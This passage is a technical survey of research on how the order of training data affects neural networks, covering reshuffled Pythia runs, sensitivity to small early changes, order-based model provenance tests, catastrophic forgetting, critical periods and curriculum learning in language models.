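The three weight-only runs began with new random weights, but by step 1 their weights were exactly those of the original Pythia-160M, apparently because something had reset them. They also followed the original data order. All that remained of the new weights was one gradient, which the Adam optimizer had already added to its running averages. Yet by the end of training, the parameters of these runs were about as far from the original model's as those of the runs with a different data order.

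This accident provides a baseline that studies of data order usually lack. A single gradient soon fades from the optimizer's averages, but its effect on the early steps moved the final parameters about as far as reshuffling the whole corpus did. Any small disturbance would therefore probably have produced much of the distance between two shuffled runs, so that distance is weak evidence of an effect specific to order.

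The data-only runs are closer to their description. They share the original starting weights and use a different data order from the original. But their order also differs from that of the full runs with the same seed numbers, which it was supposed to match, so researchers can't pair the two sets to isolate the effect of the starting weights. Tang and colleagues discovered the mismatch by looking at rare tokens. A token's entry in the model's input table stays essentially unchanged until the token appears in training, so the entries still unchanged at an early checkpoint can be used to tell whether two runs had the same data order.

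To replace the faulty runs, Tang and colleagues trained two models with new starting weights and the original data order. They also repeated the original run with both seeds unchanged, on eight graphics processors instead of 32. Using fewer processors changes the sequence in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors.

They wanted to study subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through unrelated data. For example, they fine-tune a teacher model to prefer dogs, then have it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may become more likely to name the dog as its favorite animal. The effect tends to be strongest when the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, so its strength gives a rough idea of how closely two models are related.

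| What the two starting models share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (they are the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The controls are students trained on numbers from a model without the preference, and the gain is the increase in the probability of the preferred animal. Changing the data order sharply reduced the transfer, and changing the starting weights reduced it further. But Tang and colleagues also tested the repeat of the original run, in which only the hardware had changed, and transfer between it and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. The drop in the table for a different data order thus seems to come from the general instability of training,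 as the distance between parameters did.

The measure also depends on how students learn from the teacher. When they learned from its next-token probabilities instead of its lists of numbers, student-teacher pairs that started as the same model had no consistent advantage.

### How a single weight can redirect a run

In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues studied this instability under tighter control, mostly in small image classifiers. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, and changed the copy very slightly. They then trained both networks to the end on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so any difference at the end must come from that change. In one version, the change was a small training step on a randomly chosen batch, which amounts to inserting an extra batch into the data order.

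To judge whether the two networks have really separated, Kwok and colleagues blend their parameters in varying proportions and measure the loss of each blend. With α as the share of the first network, θ and θ′ as the two sets of parameters, and L as the training loss, the barrier between the networks is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. A barrier of zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, and a high barrier means that a ridge separates them.

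At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a high barrier. After 0.5% of the training run, the same small changes had much less effect, and halfway through, it took a change about a tenth as large as the initial weights to raise a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower rise in the learning rate made the early phase more stable, but even together they didn't eliminate the sensitivity.

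Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons arranged differently, and that alone would create a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's. This did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal representations also differed, so the two had probably learned somewhat different functions.

This was a more controlled version of an earlier result. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing one random bit in a network's starting weights caused about as much disagreement between the finished networks as changing every source of randomness. The variation in performance stayed about the same for training lengths from 50 to 2,000 passes. Jordan replicated the main result, but found that it depended on how long the networks trained.

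It may also explain why researchers have disagreed about whether order or starting weights matter more. Jordan lists one study in which fixing the data order did not reduce disagreement between runs, and another in which order mattered more than starting weights. If almost any early disturbance can produce the full amount of variation, then fixing the order reduces it little while something else still varies, and there may be no definite share of the variation due to order.

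Late data may influence the finished model as much as early data does, despite the fading sensitivity. An early change in the data can send a run into another valley, but almost at random, much as changing one weight would. A late change usually leaves the model in the same valley but can still shift its position there, in a way that depends on what the late data contains.

It is also unclear how far the pattern holds for language models. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a version of OLMo, earlier and larger changes again produced higher barriers. But longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable, and on two of the BERT tasks the model with the most pretraining was the least stable. The distance between two sets of parameters also had little or no correlation with the barrier between them in these models. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the distances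 Tang and colleagues measured.

### Detecting the shuffle in a finished model

Despite this instability, a random shuffle leaves a trace in the model that its developer can recognize. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this trace to test whether one model descends from another. A palimpsest is a parchment with new writing on top of old. Similarly, language models give slightly higher probabilities to text from later in training but keep a faint record of earlier text.

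Suppose a developer suspects that a company is selling a fine-tuned copy of the developer's model. To test this, the developer takes a random sample of the original training sequences and obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. The developer then computes Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the sequences' ranking by probability and their order in the original run. If the suspect model is a copy, it should tend to assign higher probabilities to later sequences, and ρ should be slightly above zero.

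Some sequences are much easier to predict than others regardless of when the model saw them, which hides the trend. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each probability by the probability an unrelated model gives the same sequence. The best choice was a model trained on almost the same data in another order. Such a reference model cut the number of sequences they needed to about a tenth.

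The test uses the developer's random shuffle of the data to determine whether a correlation is too high to be luck. If the suspect model is unrelated to the original run, its probabilities would have been the same however the data was shuffled, so every ordering of the sampled sequences is equally likely. With four sequences there are 24 orderings, and only one puts the sequences in perfect order of probability, so an unrelated model has exactly a 1 in 24 chance of producing a perfect correlation.

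The p-value is the chance that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least as high as the one observed. It is exact because it depends only on the shuffle and requires no assumptions about the text or how anyone built the suspect model. The developer makes the data exchangeable by shuffling it, whereas the Bayesian baseline had to assume that its data was exchangeable. For large samples, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula instead of counting orderings.

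They tested more than 40 fine-tuned derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. The exceptions included four Pythia derivatives, all from the smallest Pythia model in the test, and fine-tuning had badly damaged the general language ability of three of them. The test also revealed an error in the records of Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a popular research model. It is documented as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

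The trace of the data order can last a long time. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. Another still showed it after 2.3 trillion more tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴. Detecting the trace after that much training took hundreds of millions of tokens of queries.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also had a nearly matched comparison, using three versions of OLMo 2 that the Allen Institute had trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, about the last 1% of pretraining. They took 640 tokens of text generated by one version and checked whether that version gave the text a higher probability than the other two did. The median p-value was about 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The p-values varied widely from sample to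 sample, but they suggest that reshuffling even the last 1% slightly changes the text a model generates.

The order of the shuffle therefore affects the finished model, but not necessarily by much. A very small p-value shows only that an effect exists, and the correlations here were typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

With n sequences, chance produces correlations of around 1/√n. For a million sequences that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the typical noise, and its p-value is about 10⁻²³. With 10,000 sequences, the same correlation would be about the size of the noise. In either case, the model would rank the later of two randomly chosen training sequences higher only about 50.3% of the time.

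This helps reconcile the result with an earlier one. Biderman and colleagues, who introduced the Pythia models in 2023, reported that a sequence's position in training had little effect on whether a model memorized it, meaning it could reproduce the sequence word for word. Most sequences are far from being memorized, so a slight rise in probability pushes few of them over that threshold. A count of memorized sequences can therefore look the same throughout training even though a rank correlation over a million sequences shows a trend.

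Order may leave other traces, for example in a model's internal activations, but a random shuffle limits how much they can affect behavior. It spreads recipes, court rulings and computer code evenly over the run, so the last 1% contains some of everything and every subject shares the slight advantage of late examples. This limit disappears when a developer deliberately sorts the corpus or trains on one kind of data after another.

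## Training in stages: what is forgotten and what remains

A model that moves on to a new kind of data usually gets worse at the old kind. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is the most familiar effect of data order. Much of it occurs because the model trained on the new data more recently. It is harder to tell whether the earlier order still matters once the model has trained again on all the data together.

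### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A linear model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to produce forgetting. Both weights start at 0. Task A requires that w₁ = 1, and task B requires that w₁ + w₂ = 0. Each task's solutions form a line, and the two lines cross at (1, −1), the only point that solves both.

Suppose the model trains on each task until the error on that task is zero. Gradient descent then moves the weights along the shortest path to the task's line. On task B, for example, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the weights move at right angles to the line w₁ + w₂ = 0.

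If A comes first, the model moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and training on B then moves it to (0.5, −0.5). Its squared error on A falls from 1 to 0, then rises to 0.25. If B comes first, the model stays at (0, 0), which already solves B. Training on A then moves it to (1, 0), raising its squared error on B from 0 to 1.

If the model keeps alternating between the tasks, the difference disappears.

| Passes through both tasks | A then B | B then A |
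|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.75) | (1, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0.875, −0.875) | (1, −0.75) |
| 10 | (0.999, −0.999) | (1, −0.998) |

Each pass halves the gap between the two orders, and both approach (1, −1), because that point solves both tasks. In the earlier one-parameter example, no value of the parameter minimized both losses, so a constant learning rate kept the two orders apart.

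Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove that the same holds for linear models with any number of weights, as long as some setting of the weights solves every task. They measure forgetting as the average squared error over the tasks seen so far, which after one pass is 0.125 for A then B and 0.5 for B then A. If a model's weights start at zero and it cycles through the tasks, it approaches the smallest weights that solve them all, whatever the order. It may do so arbitrarily slowly, but its forgetting falls to zero at a guaranteed rate. Without repetition there is no such guarantee, and they construct long sequences of tasks on which forgetting is about as bad as it can be.

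Repetition therefore erases the effect of order in a linear model of this kind. Any lasting effect of order in a real network must have another explanation.

One possible trace of earlier training is a change in the weights that doesn't affect the output. Plain gradient descent in very small steps rules out such a trace in a model that multiplies its input by a × b, where a and b are both weights. Many pairs of weights give the same product, but this kind of training keeps a² − b² constant, so when the product returns to an earlier value, both weights do too.

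Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, found the same behavior in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Four numbers computed from the weights fully determine what their linear network does. Six more have no effect on its output but influence how it learns. Ger and Barak trained the network on task A, then on B, then on A again, and all ten numbers returned exactly to their values after the first round of A. When they added noise to the training targets or switched to the Adam optimizer, the six that don't affect the output no longer had to return.

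Nonlinear networks don't have this protection even under plain gradient descent. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical networks. One network in each pair first learned to remember the latest pulse in a signal, and the other learned to add up its inputs. Both then learned the same third task. Without noise, a simple classifier could identify which task each network had learned first from either the numbers that affect the output, which still differed by tiny amounts, or the numbers that don't. After Ger and Barak added a little noise to both sets, the classifier could identify the first task only from the numbers that don't affect the output.

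Language models are nonlinear, and developers train them with Adam-like optimizers, so neither condition for a clean return holds. But these simulated networks are tiny, and they show only that a lasting trace is possible.

### Digit classifiers with the same final phase

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, looked for a lasting trace of training order in networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The two networks in each pair start from the same random weights. One trains for ten passes on the digits 0 to 4 (task A) and then for ten on 5 to 9 (task B), while the other trains on B and then A. Both then train on all ten digits (phase C), with the same batches in the same order. This final phase removes most of the recency effect.

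Mutlu also resets the optimizer's running averages before phase C, so any trace that remains must be in the weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis urge researchers to report whether they do this.

To compare the networks internally, Mutlu uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one takes the activations that a layer produces for every test image, subtracts their average, and computes the dot product for every pair of images. This gives a table of which images the network represents as similar. With K as the table for one network and L as the table for the other,

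CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of images i and j. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rearranging a network's neurons doesn't change its table, so two networks that differ only in the arrangement of their neurons count as identical. The history score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so 0 means perfect agreement.

Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps of phase C. At that point their average history score was 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers on about 3% of the images.

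More shared training didn't close the gap. Mutlu trained five new pairs for 50,000 steps of phase C, or about 128 passes through its images. The history score averaged 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, when the networks still disagreed on 2.9% of images. Five pairs are too few to show that the score was rising, but it was clearly not falling towards zero.

It is much less clear how much of this difference comes from task order. Mutlu reports no control pairs that learned the tasks in the same order with different shuffles. The experiments on reshuffling and on changing a single weight showed that almost any early disturbance can lead two networks to different solutions, so those pairs might well have scored above zero too. The 0.139 therefore combines the effect of task order with the ordinary instability of training, in unknown proportions.

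How often the networks disagreed hints that task order has some effect. After 10,000 steps of phase C, they got about 1.4% and 1.5% of test images wrong and disagreed on 2.7%. Classifiers that differ only in their seeds typically disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong, which would be about 1.5% here. The comparison is loose because that pattern comes from other networks and other images.

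Mutlu also tested how usable the representations are by freezing the networks and training a new linear classifier on the activations of one layer. With 500 labeled examples per digit, the two histories were practically equivalent, so neither network had lost information needed for the task. With 50 examples per digit, the networks that had learned A first did better by about half a point on average, and in 15 of the 20 pairs. General instability would favor neither order, so a consistent advantage for one is better evidence of an order effect than the history score. The effect is small, and it faded as the number of examples grew.

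To check whether the result depended on splitting the digits into two groups, Mutlu ran another version in which both tasks contained all ten digits, upright in task A and rotated 90 degrees in task B. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average history score was 0.162.

Neurons that stop learning may be part of the explanation. The networks use ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's input is negative. No gradient then passes through the neuron, so if an early task pushes its input below zero for every image, it can stay there. When Mutlu replaced ReLU with a version that lets a small signal through for negative inputs, the history score after 50,000 steps fell from 0.155 to 0.115. It fell in all five pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

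In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to separate the effect of an early task from random divergence. They took two copies of an image classifier that had learned one task, taught each copy a different second task, and then trained both on identical batches. From one set of runs, they worked out the main directions in which each second task moved the network's representations. In new pairs of networks, later training moved each network more along the directions of its own second task than along those of the other network's second task. This held on average for all four network designs and both image collections. Because the directions came from separate runs, the quirks of a single run can't explain the difference. However, the two copies had seen different data, so the experiment shows a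 lasting effect of early content and not of order alone.

### Telling when a language model learned about something

The trace can be much easier to read in a language model. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced each name with a random string so the model could not connect the facts with anything from pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

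Afterwards they asked the model what each string meant, a question that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, and recorded its activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell people in the first group from people in the last. The probe was right about 90% of the time on people not used to train it. It was less accurate at telling neighboring groups apart, especially early ones. The average activations of the six groups also lay along a line in the order of training, and the line pointed in roughly the same direction in four runs with different strings.

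This trace is far clearer than the one left by randomly shuffling a whole corpus, probably because all the facts about a person arrived together.

If the six groups had differed in content, a probe could have told them apart without any trace of timing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ruled this out by fine-tuning a model on all six groups mixed together from the start, which left the probe's accuracy at 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was also 50% when they tested a model without any fine-tuning and when they shuffled the probe's training labels.

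They also tested whether the activations reflect the first or the last time the model was trained on a group. After the six stages, they trained the model again on one of the earlier groups. That group moved to the most recent end of the line, which suggests that the activations reflect the last exposure. The amount of training also mattered, since giving one stage 15 passes instead of five moved its group further in the same direction.

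Recency alone doesn't explain why the trace lasted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together, so that it had seen every group equally recently. The probe's accuracy for the first and last groups fell from about 90% to about 63%. In a version with more natural names and more varied wording, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. Most of the fall came in the first few passes, after which accuracy stayed nearly flat. The learning rate was constant, so the trace didn't survive merely because the training steps had become too small to remove it. The researchers suggest that nothing in gradient descent pushes the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

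The probe might have been detecting something simpler, such as the model's confidence about each person. To check this, the researchers selected training examples for the probe so that the two groups matched on six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size. They separately matched the groups on seven statistics of the model's output, including several measures of confidence. At eight of the last ten token positions, matching reduced the probe's accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. Measures based on the text the model went on to write explained a few percentage points of the accuracy at most positions. Some mixture of confidence and familiarity that the researchers did not measure could still account for the rest.

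The trace is also too coarse to date each training example reliably. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe identified the stage in which the model had seen a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal entirely.

The order of training thus changed the model's internal state in a way that 30 passes of shuffled training did not undo. This is only indirect evidence against the strictest readings of Betker's claim, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not show that the trace changes the model's ordinary answers. They did show that a model can learn to use this trace. After further fine-tuning to identify which of two stages a string came from, a model answered correctly for 79.8% of new strings. The main result also held for Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters and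 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

### Critical periods

The traces described so far had little effect on performance. A more serious possibility is a critical period, a stretch early in development when a temporary problem does permanent damage. For example, a kitten that has one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye.

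Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred photographs and then for another 160 passes on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the finished network was much less accurate than one trained only on sharp photographs, making up to three times as many errors. This loss of accuracy also occurred when they kept the learning rate constant, so a falling learning rate was not the cause.

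In that experiment, the blurred photographs were extra data, so networks trained on blur for longer also saw more data. Achille and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of timing by fixing the blur at 40 passes and varying when it began. Blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or no harm when it began after accuracy had leveled off.

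The kind of data also mattered. Turning the photographs upside down or scrambling the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about photographs. Achille and colleagues argue that a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images have no fine detail, and that later training can't fully correct this.

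*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. The networks were trained to fill in missing entries in 10,000-cell tables, first in one table and then in another with a simpler structure. In networks with two or three layers, long training on the first table left lasting errors on the second, and more layers made the damage worse. Networks with one layer were unaffected, like the two-weight model, although a single layer can't fill in missing entries well anyway.

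The damage was present when the networks were shown 2,000 of the cells but absent when they were shown 3,000 or 4,000. When few cells are shown, many different tables fit them, and a network's training history affects which one it learns. With more cells, fewer tables fit, so the history matters less. This suggests a limit on Betker's claim: a dataset can override the order of training when it determines the answer, but is less able to when several answers fit the data.

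*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports a related drawback of training in stages. Image classifiers trained first on a random half of the data and then on all of it did worse on new images than classifiers trained on all of it from the start. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, did not do significantly worse when trained in stages.

Language is the best-known case of a critical period in people, who tend to learn a second language less well if they start after childhood. Adults also rarely lose their first language when they stop hearing it, although young children can. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models follow the same pattern. They trained two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, from scratch on 600 million tokens each of English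 and either German or Finnish, with six passes through each language. Some runs alternated between the two languages and others finished one before starting the other, but both kinds used the same examples the same number of times.

The models that began English only after finishing German or Finnish ended up slightly better at English than the models that had alternated between languages from the beginning. With 48 passes per language instead of six, the two groups were about equal. The late starters probably benefited from having just trained on only English. Even with that advantage, they would have been clearly worse if a critical period for learning a new language had ended before they began English.

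Models trained first on English and then only on another language quickly lost almost everything they had learned of English. The loss was still large when they trained for longer on the first language before the switch. Mixing English into the second phase prevented a large loss, though it also gave the models more English in total.

Constantinescu and colleagues could produce the human pattern only by building it into training with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that were important for the first language. The models then kept more of their first language but learned the second much less well. Without the penalty, they forgot the first language and showed no critical period.

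*Beetle* (Salhan, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) tracked this forgetting during training in 285 bilingual models, all with English as the second language. When English was introduced, the loss on the first language jumped, then partly recovered as the models continued training on both. In the runs with 100 million tokens, models trained on an even mixture from the start did best on English grammar, averaging 61.6% on a test where guessing scores 50%. The next best schedule averaged 56.3%. The difference could come entirely from the amount of English rather than from starting it early, because English made up half of the even mixture but only 10% to 33.5% of the data in the other schedules.

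Constantinescu and colleagues also note that restarting the learning rate when the second language began, as is usual in fine-tuning, may have made their models more adaptable. A developer who adds a language at the very end of pretraining, without a restart, would train at a learning rate close to zero. The model might then learn little of the new language and lose little of the old one. This would look like a critical period, but the cause would be the learning-rate schedule rather than anything the model had learned.

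## Sorting examples by difficulty, and orders designed to change the result

Researchers who try to improve a model through data order alone most often use a curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones. A curriculum contradicts Betker's claim if it makes the finished model better, or just different, but not if it only saves computation by reaching the same performance sooner.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the idea prominent in machine learning in 2009. Later results conflicted, and in some experiments, training on the hardest examples first worked as well or better. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tried to resolve this conflict in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) by training more than 25,000 image classifiers. They sorted the images by a difficulty score and used a pacing function to set how much of the sorted data the model could draw on at each step. They tested 180 pacing functions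 with the easiest images first, the hardest first, and a random order in which the pool of images still grew over time.

At the usual length of training, no order significantly beat ordinary shuffling. Many curricula beat the average shuffled run, but when hundreds of variants are tried, some will win by luck. To give shuffling the same advantage, Wu and colleagues divided 540 shuffled runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. The apparent gains disappeared. One reason may be that networks already learn easy images first when the data is shuffled. They learned the images in a similar order across runs and across related designs, and sorting from easy to hard hardly changed that order.

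Easy-first curricula did help when training lasted only one to five passes, or when 20 to 80% of the labels were scrambled. The short-training result is relevant to language models, which train on most of their text about once. But these curricula also change how often the model trains on each example, so neither gain is purely an effect of order. A model that spends 80% of its steps on the easiest fifth of the data, and the rest on all of it, trains on each easy example 21 times as often as each hard one. With scrambled labels, the best schedules at two of the noise levels never used the mislabeled images.

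### Curricula in language-model pretraining

Early results for language models were also discouraging. *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling* (Campos, 2021) tried a variety of linguistic curricula and found no compelling evidence that they improved pretraining.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, by Elgaar and Amiri, comes much closer to a matched comparison than the image experiments. They cut the Pile into sequences of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on these same sequences in four orders, for 300 billion tokens. One order was random. The others sorted the sequences by the average age at which people learn their words, by average word frequency, or by verb variation:

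verb variation = number of different verbs / √(total number of verbs)

A passage with nine different verbs scores 3, while one that uses three verbs three times each scores 1.

Sequences with higher scores tended to have higher loss, with average correlations of 0.62 to 0.76. But the scores don't match what a teacher would call difficulty. Words missing from the dictionaries used to compute the scores can count as zero, so the "easy" end contains a lot of source code, tables and markup. The frequency curriculum even begins with the rarest words. The "hard" end includes repetitive strings, keyword spam and lists of Spanish verbs with translations.

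The 14-million-parameter model went through the same broad training phases in all four orders, but the time it spent in each phase depended on the order. Up to 60 billion tokens, losses were similar across orders at every model size. The clearest difference came later, when the loss of the small models trained in random order began to rise again. At the same time, a few directions came to dominate their output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a probability for every token. A small model's output layer has too few dimensions to represent every pattern of next-token probabilities, and this limit seems to cause problems late in training.

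The curricula largely prevented this deterioration in models with up to 160 million parameters. The difference almost disappeared at 410 million parameters, and a comparison of two orders at 1 billion also found only small effects. Order therefore affected the finished small models, not just how fast they trained, but the benefit may be of little use to developers of large models.

Elgaar and Amiri also found differences on some tests of English grammar, in which the model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The table shows accuracy on two of these tests at the end of training.

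| Test and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an object, verb variation | 54.6% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Questions about an object, random | 42.4% | 55.5% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| Phrases such as "at most", word frequency | 35.5% | 62.6% | 43.8% | 80.5% | 89.1% |
| Phrases such as "at most", random | 61.9% | 63.1% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

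These differences are large at some sizes, but Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the differences were large. They also trained most sizes only once in each order. The scores seem very noisy. For example, the 70-million-parameter frequency model does worse than the 31-million-parameter one, and worse than guessing.

Sorting also moved whole sources. The frequency curriculum put much of the code from GitHub early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web text late. A model may do better on English benchmarks because it has just trained on a lot of web prose, whatever the difficulty of that prose. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variation order for one 31-million-parameter model, the accuracy advantage disappeared. However, the reversal also moved code and markup to the end, so recency could explain that too. They suggest sorting within each source, which would separate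 difficulty from topic.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports larger benefits. The researchers trained more than 200 models, mostly with half a billion parameters and on 10 billion tokens of English web text, and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks. They report that models trained with a curriculum matched the baseline's performance in 18 to 45% fewer steps, and that a curriculum followed by random sampling improved performance by up to 3.5%.

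The saving in steps mostly reflects a temporary lead. Zhang and colleagues sorted a fixed set of text strictly from easy to hard, using six different measures of difficulty. With five of the measures, the model was ahead of the shuffled baseline for about the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then narrowed, and most of the models trained on sorted text finished about level with the baseline or slightly ahead. Lexical diversity, which is low when a text repeats the same words, was one of the better measures. Sorting by it produced a best score 1.8% above the baseline's, in 17.9% fewer steps.

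The 45% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it measures the steps saved in reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. Accuracy rises slowly towards the end of a run, so a small difference in accuracy can look like a large saving in steps. The two models also trained on different samples of text, which weakens the comparison.

Some evidence suggests that sorting gives a lasting gain. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on text sorted by lexical diversity and another on shuffled text, then trained both on another 10 billion tokens in random order. The curriculum model stayed ahead, by 3.5% when they continued from its best checkpoint and by 2.6% when they continued from its last. The smaller figure is fairer because the best checkpoint came before the model had seen the hardest text, and leaving out that text helps in itself. When they shuffled only the text seen before the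 best checkpoint and trained a new model on it, that model beat the ordinary baseline but not the sorted run.

Since both models had the same kind of final phase, recency can't easily explain the 2.6% gain. A model with 3 billion parameters also gained 2.0%. In the longest test, a half-billion-parameter model was still about 3.1 points ahead after 100 billion tokens, although the sorted text made up at most a tenth of its training. That model started from the best checkpoint, so its lead may come partly from the missing hard text.

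There are reasons to be cautious about these gains. Zhang and colleagues repeated six other curricula three times, with consistent results, but did not repeat the curricula followed by random sampling. The benchmarks are also hard for such small models. One model with half a billion parameters scored 49% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Zhang and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant. Developers usually lower it during training, which would weaken the effect of the hard text at the end of a curriculum.

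*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that two new ordering methods improved stability and performance in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Curricula for language models therefore look more promising than they did in 2021, at least for short runs. But Elgaar and Amiri found only small differences at 410 million parameters and above after 300 billion tokens, which is a reason to doubt that sorting by difficulty makes a large, fully trained model much better.

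### Which languages a model finds easy

A curriculum can also change what a model is good at without improving it overall. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained small models on 96 artificial languages that differ in word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Linguists use experiments like this to ask whether the word orders common among human languages are also the easiest to learn.

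El-Naggar and colleagues trained models with a curriculum that started with three-word sentences and worked up to eight words, mixing in a few shorter sentences at each stage to limit forgetting. They measured each model's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts new sentences well, and compared it with that of models trained on shuffled sentences. For an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, the correlation between the two sets of 96 perplexities was only 0.04 on sentences of the same lengths as the training data, so there was almost no relationship between which languages were easy with shuffled data and which were easy with the curriculum. For a transformer on the longest test sentences, the correlation was 0.28. Changing the random seed generally made less difference than adding the curriculum.

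The curriculum did not improve the models in general. All three designs became worse at recognizing when a sentence had the wrong kind of verb, and the transformer's accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. Perplexity on the longest sentences generally improved for the LSTM but got worse for a simpler recurrent network.

This is evidence that order can change a model's apparent preferences, though the comparison isn't matched. The models trained for two passes in each early stage, but in the last stage they trained until they stopped improving. Three-quarters of the sentences in that last stage had eight words, so the models saw long sentences most recently and perhaps most often. Long sentences contain more complex constructions, which may be harder in some word orders than in others, so recency and repetition could explain part of the change.

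### A fixed order for modular addition

The largest effect of order comes from a toy task. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 9973, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 9973. For example, 9,000 + 2,000 gives 1,027. LeDoux trained the model on the same 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs, in four different orders, starting from the same weights each time.

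| Order of the pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the first number | 99.5% by pass 487 |
| One random shuffle, repeated on every pass | 99.5% by pass 659 |
| A new random shuffle on every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

The model trained on reshuffled pairs memorized them but could hardly add the numbers in new pairs. The model that saw the pairs sorted by answer didn't memorize them or learn to add new ones, and it scored no better than guessing.

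LeDoux's explanation uses the extra term in the two-step formula, −η H_B g_A, which is the change in batch B's gradient caused by a step on batch A. If the order changes on every pass, these extra terms point in different directions and mostly cancel, so their sum after n passes grows only in proportion to √n. If the order stays the same, they can keep pointing in a similar direction, and their sum can grow in proportion to n. Over 400 passes, the sum would grow by a factor of 20 with changing orders and could grow by a factor of 400 with a fixed order.

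The finished networks contain a clue that the order itself taught them something. A network can solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock. At frequency k, the number a has the angle

angle of a = 2π × k × a / 9973

Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding their angles, and wrapping around after a full turn corresponds to taking the remainder. Many frequencies can work.

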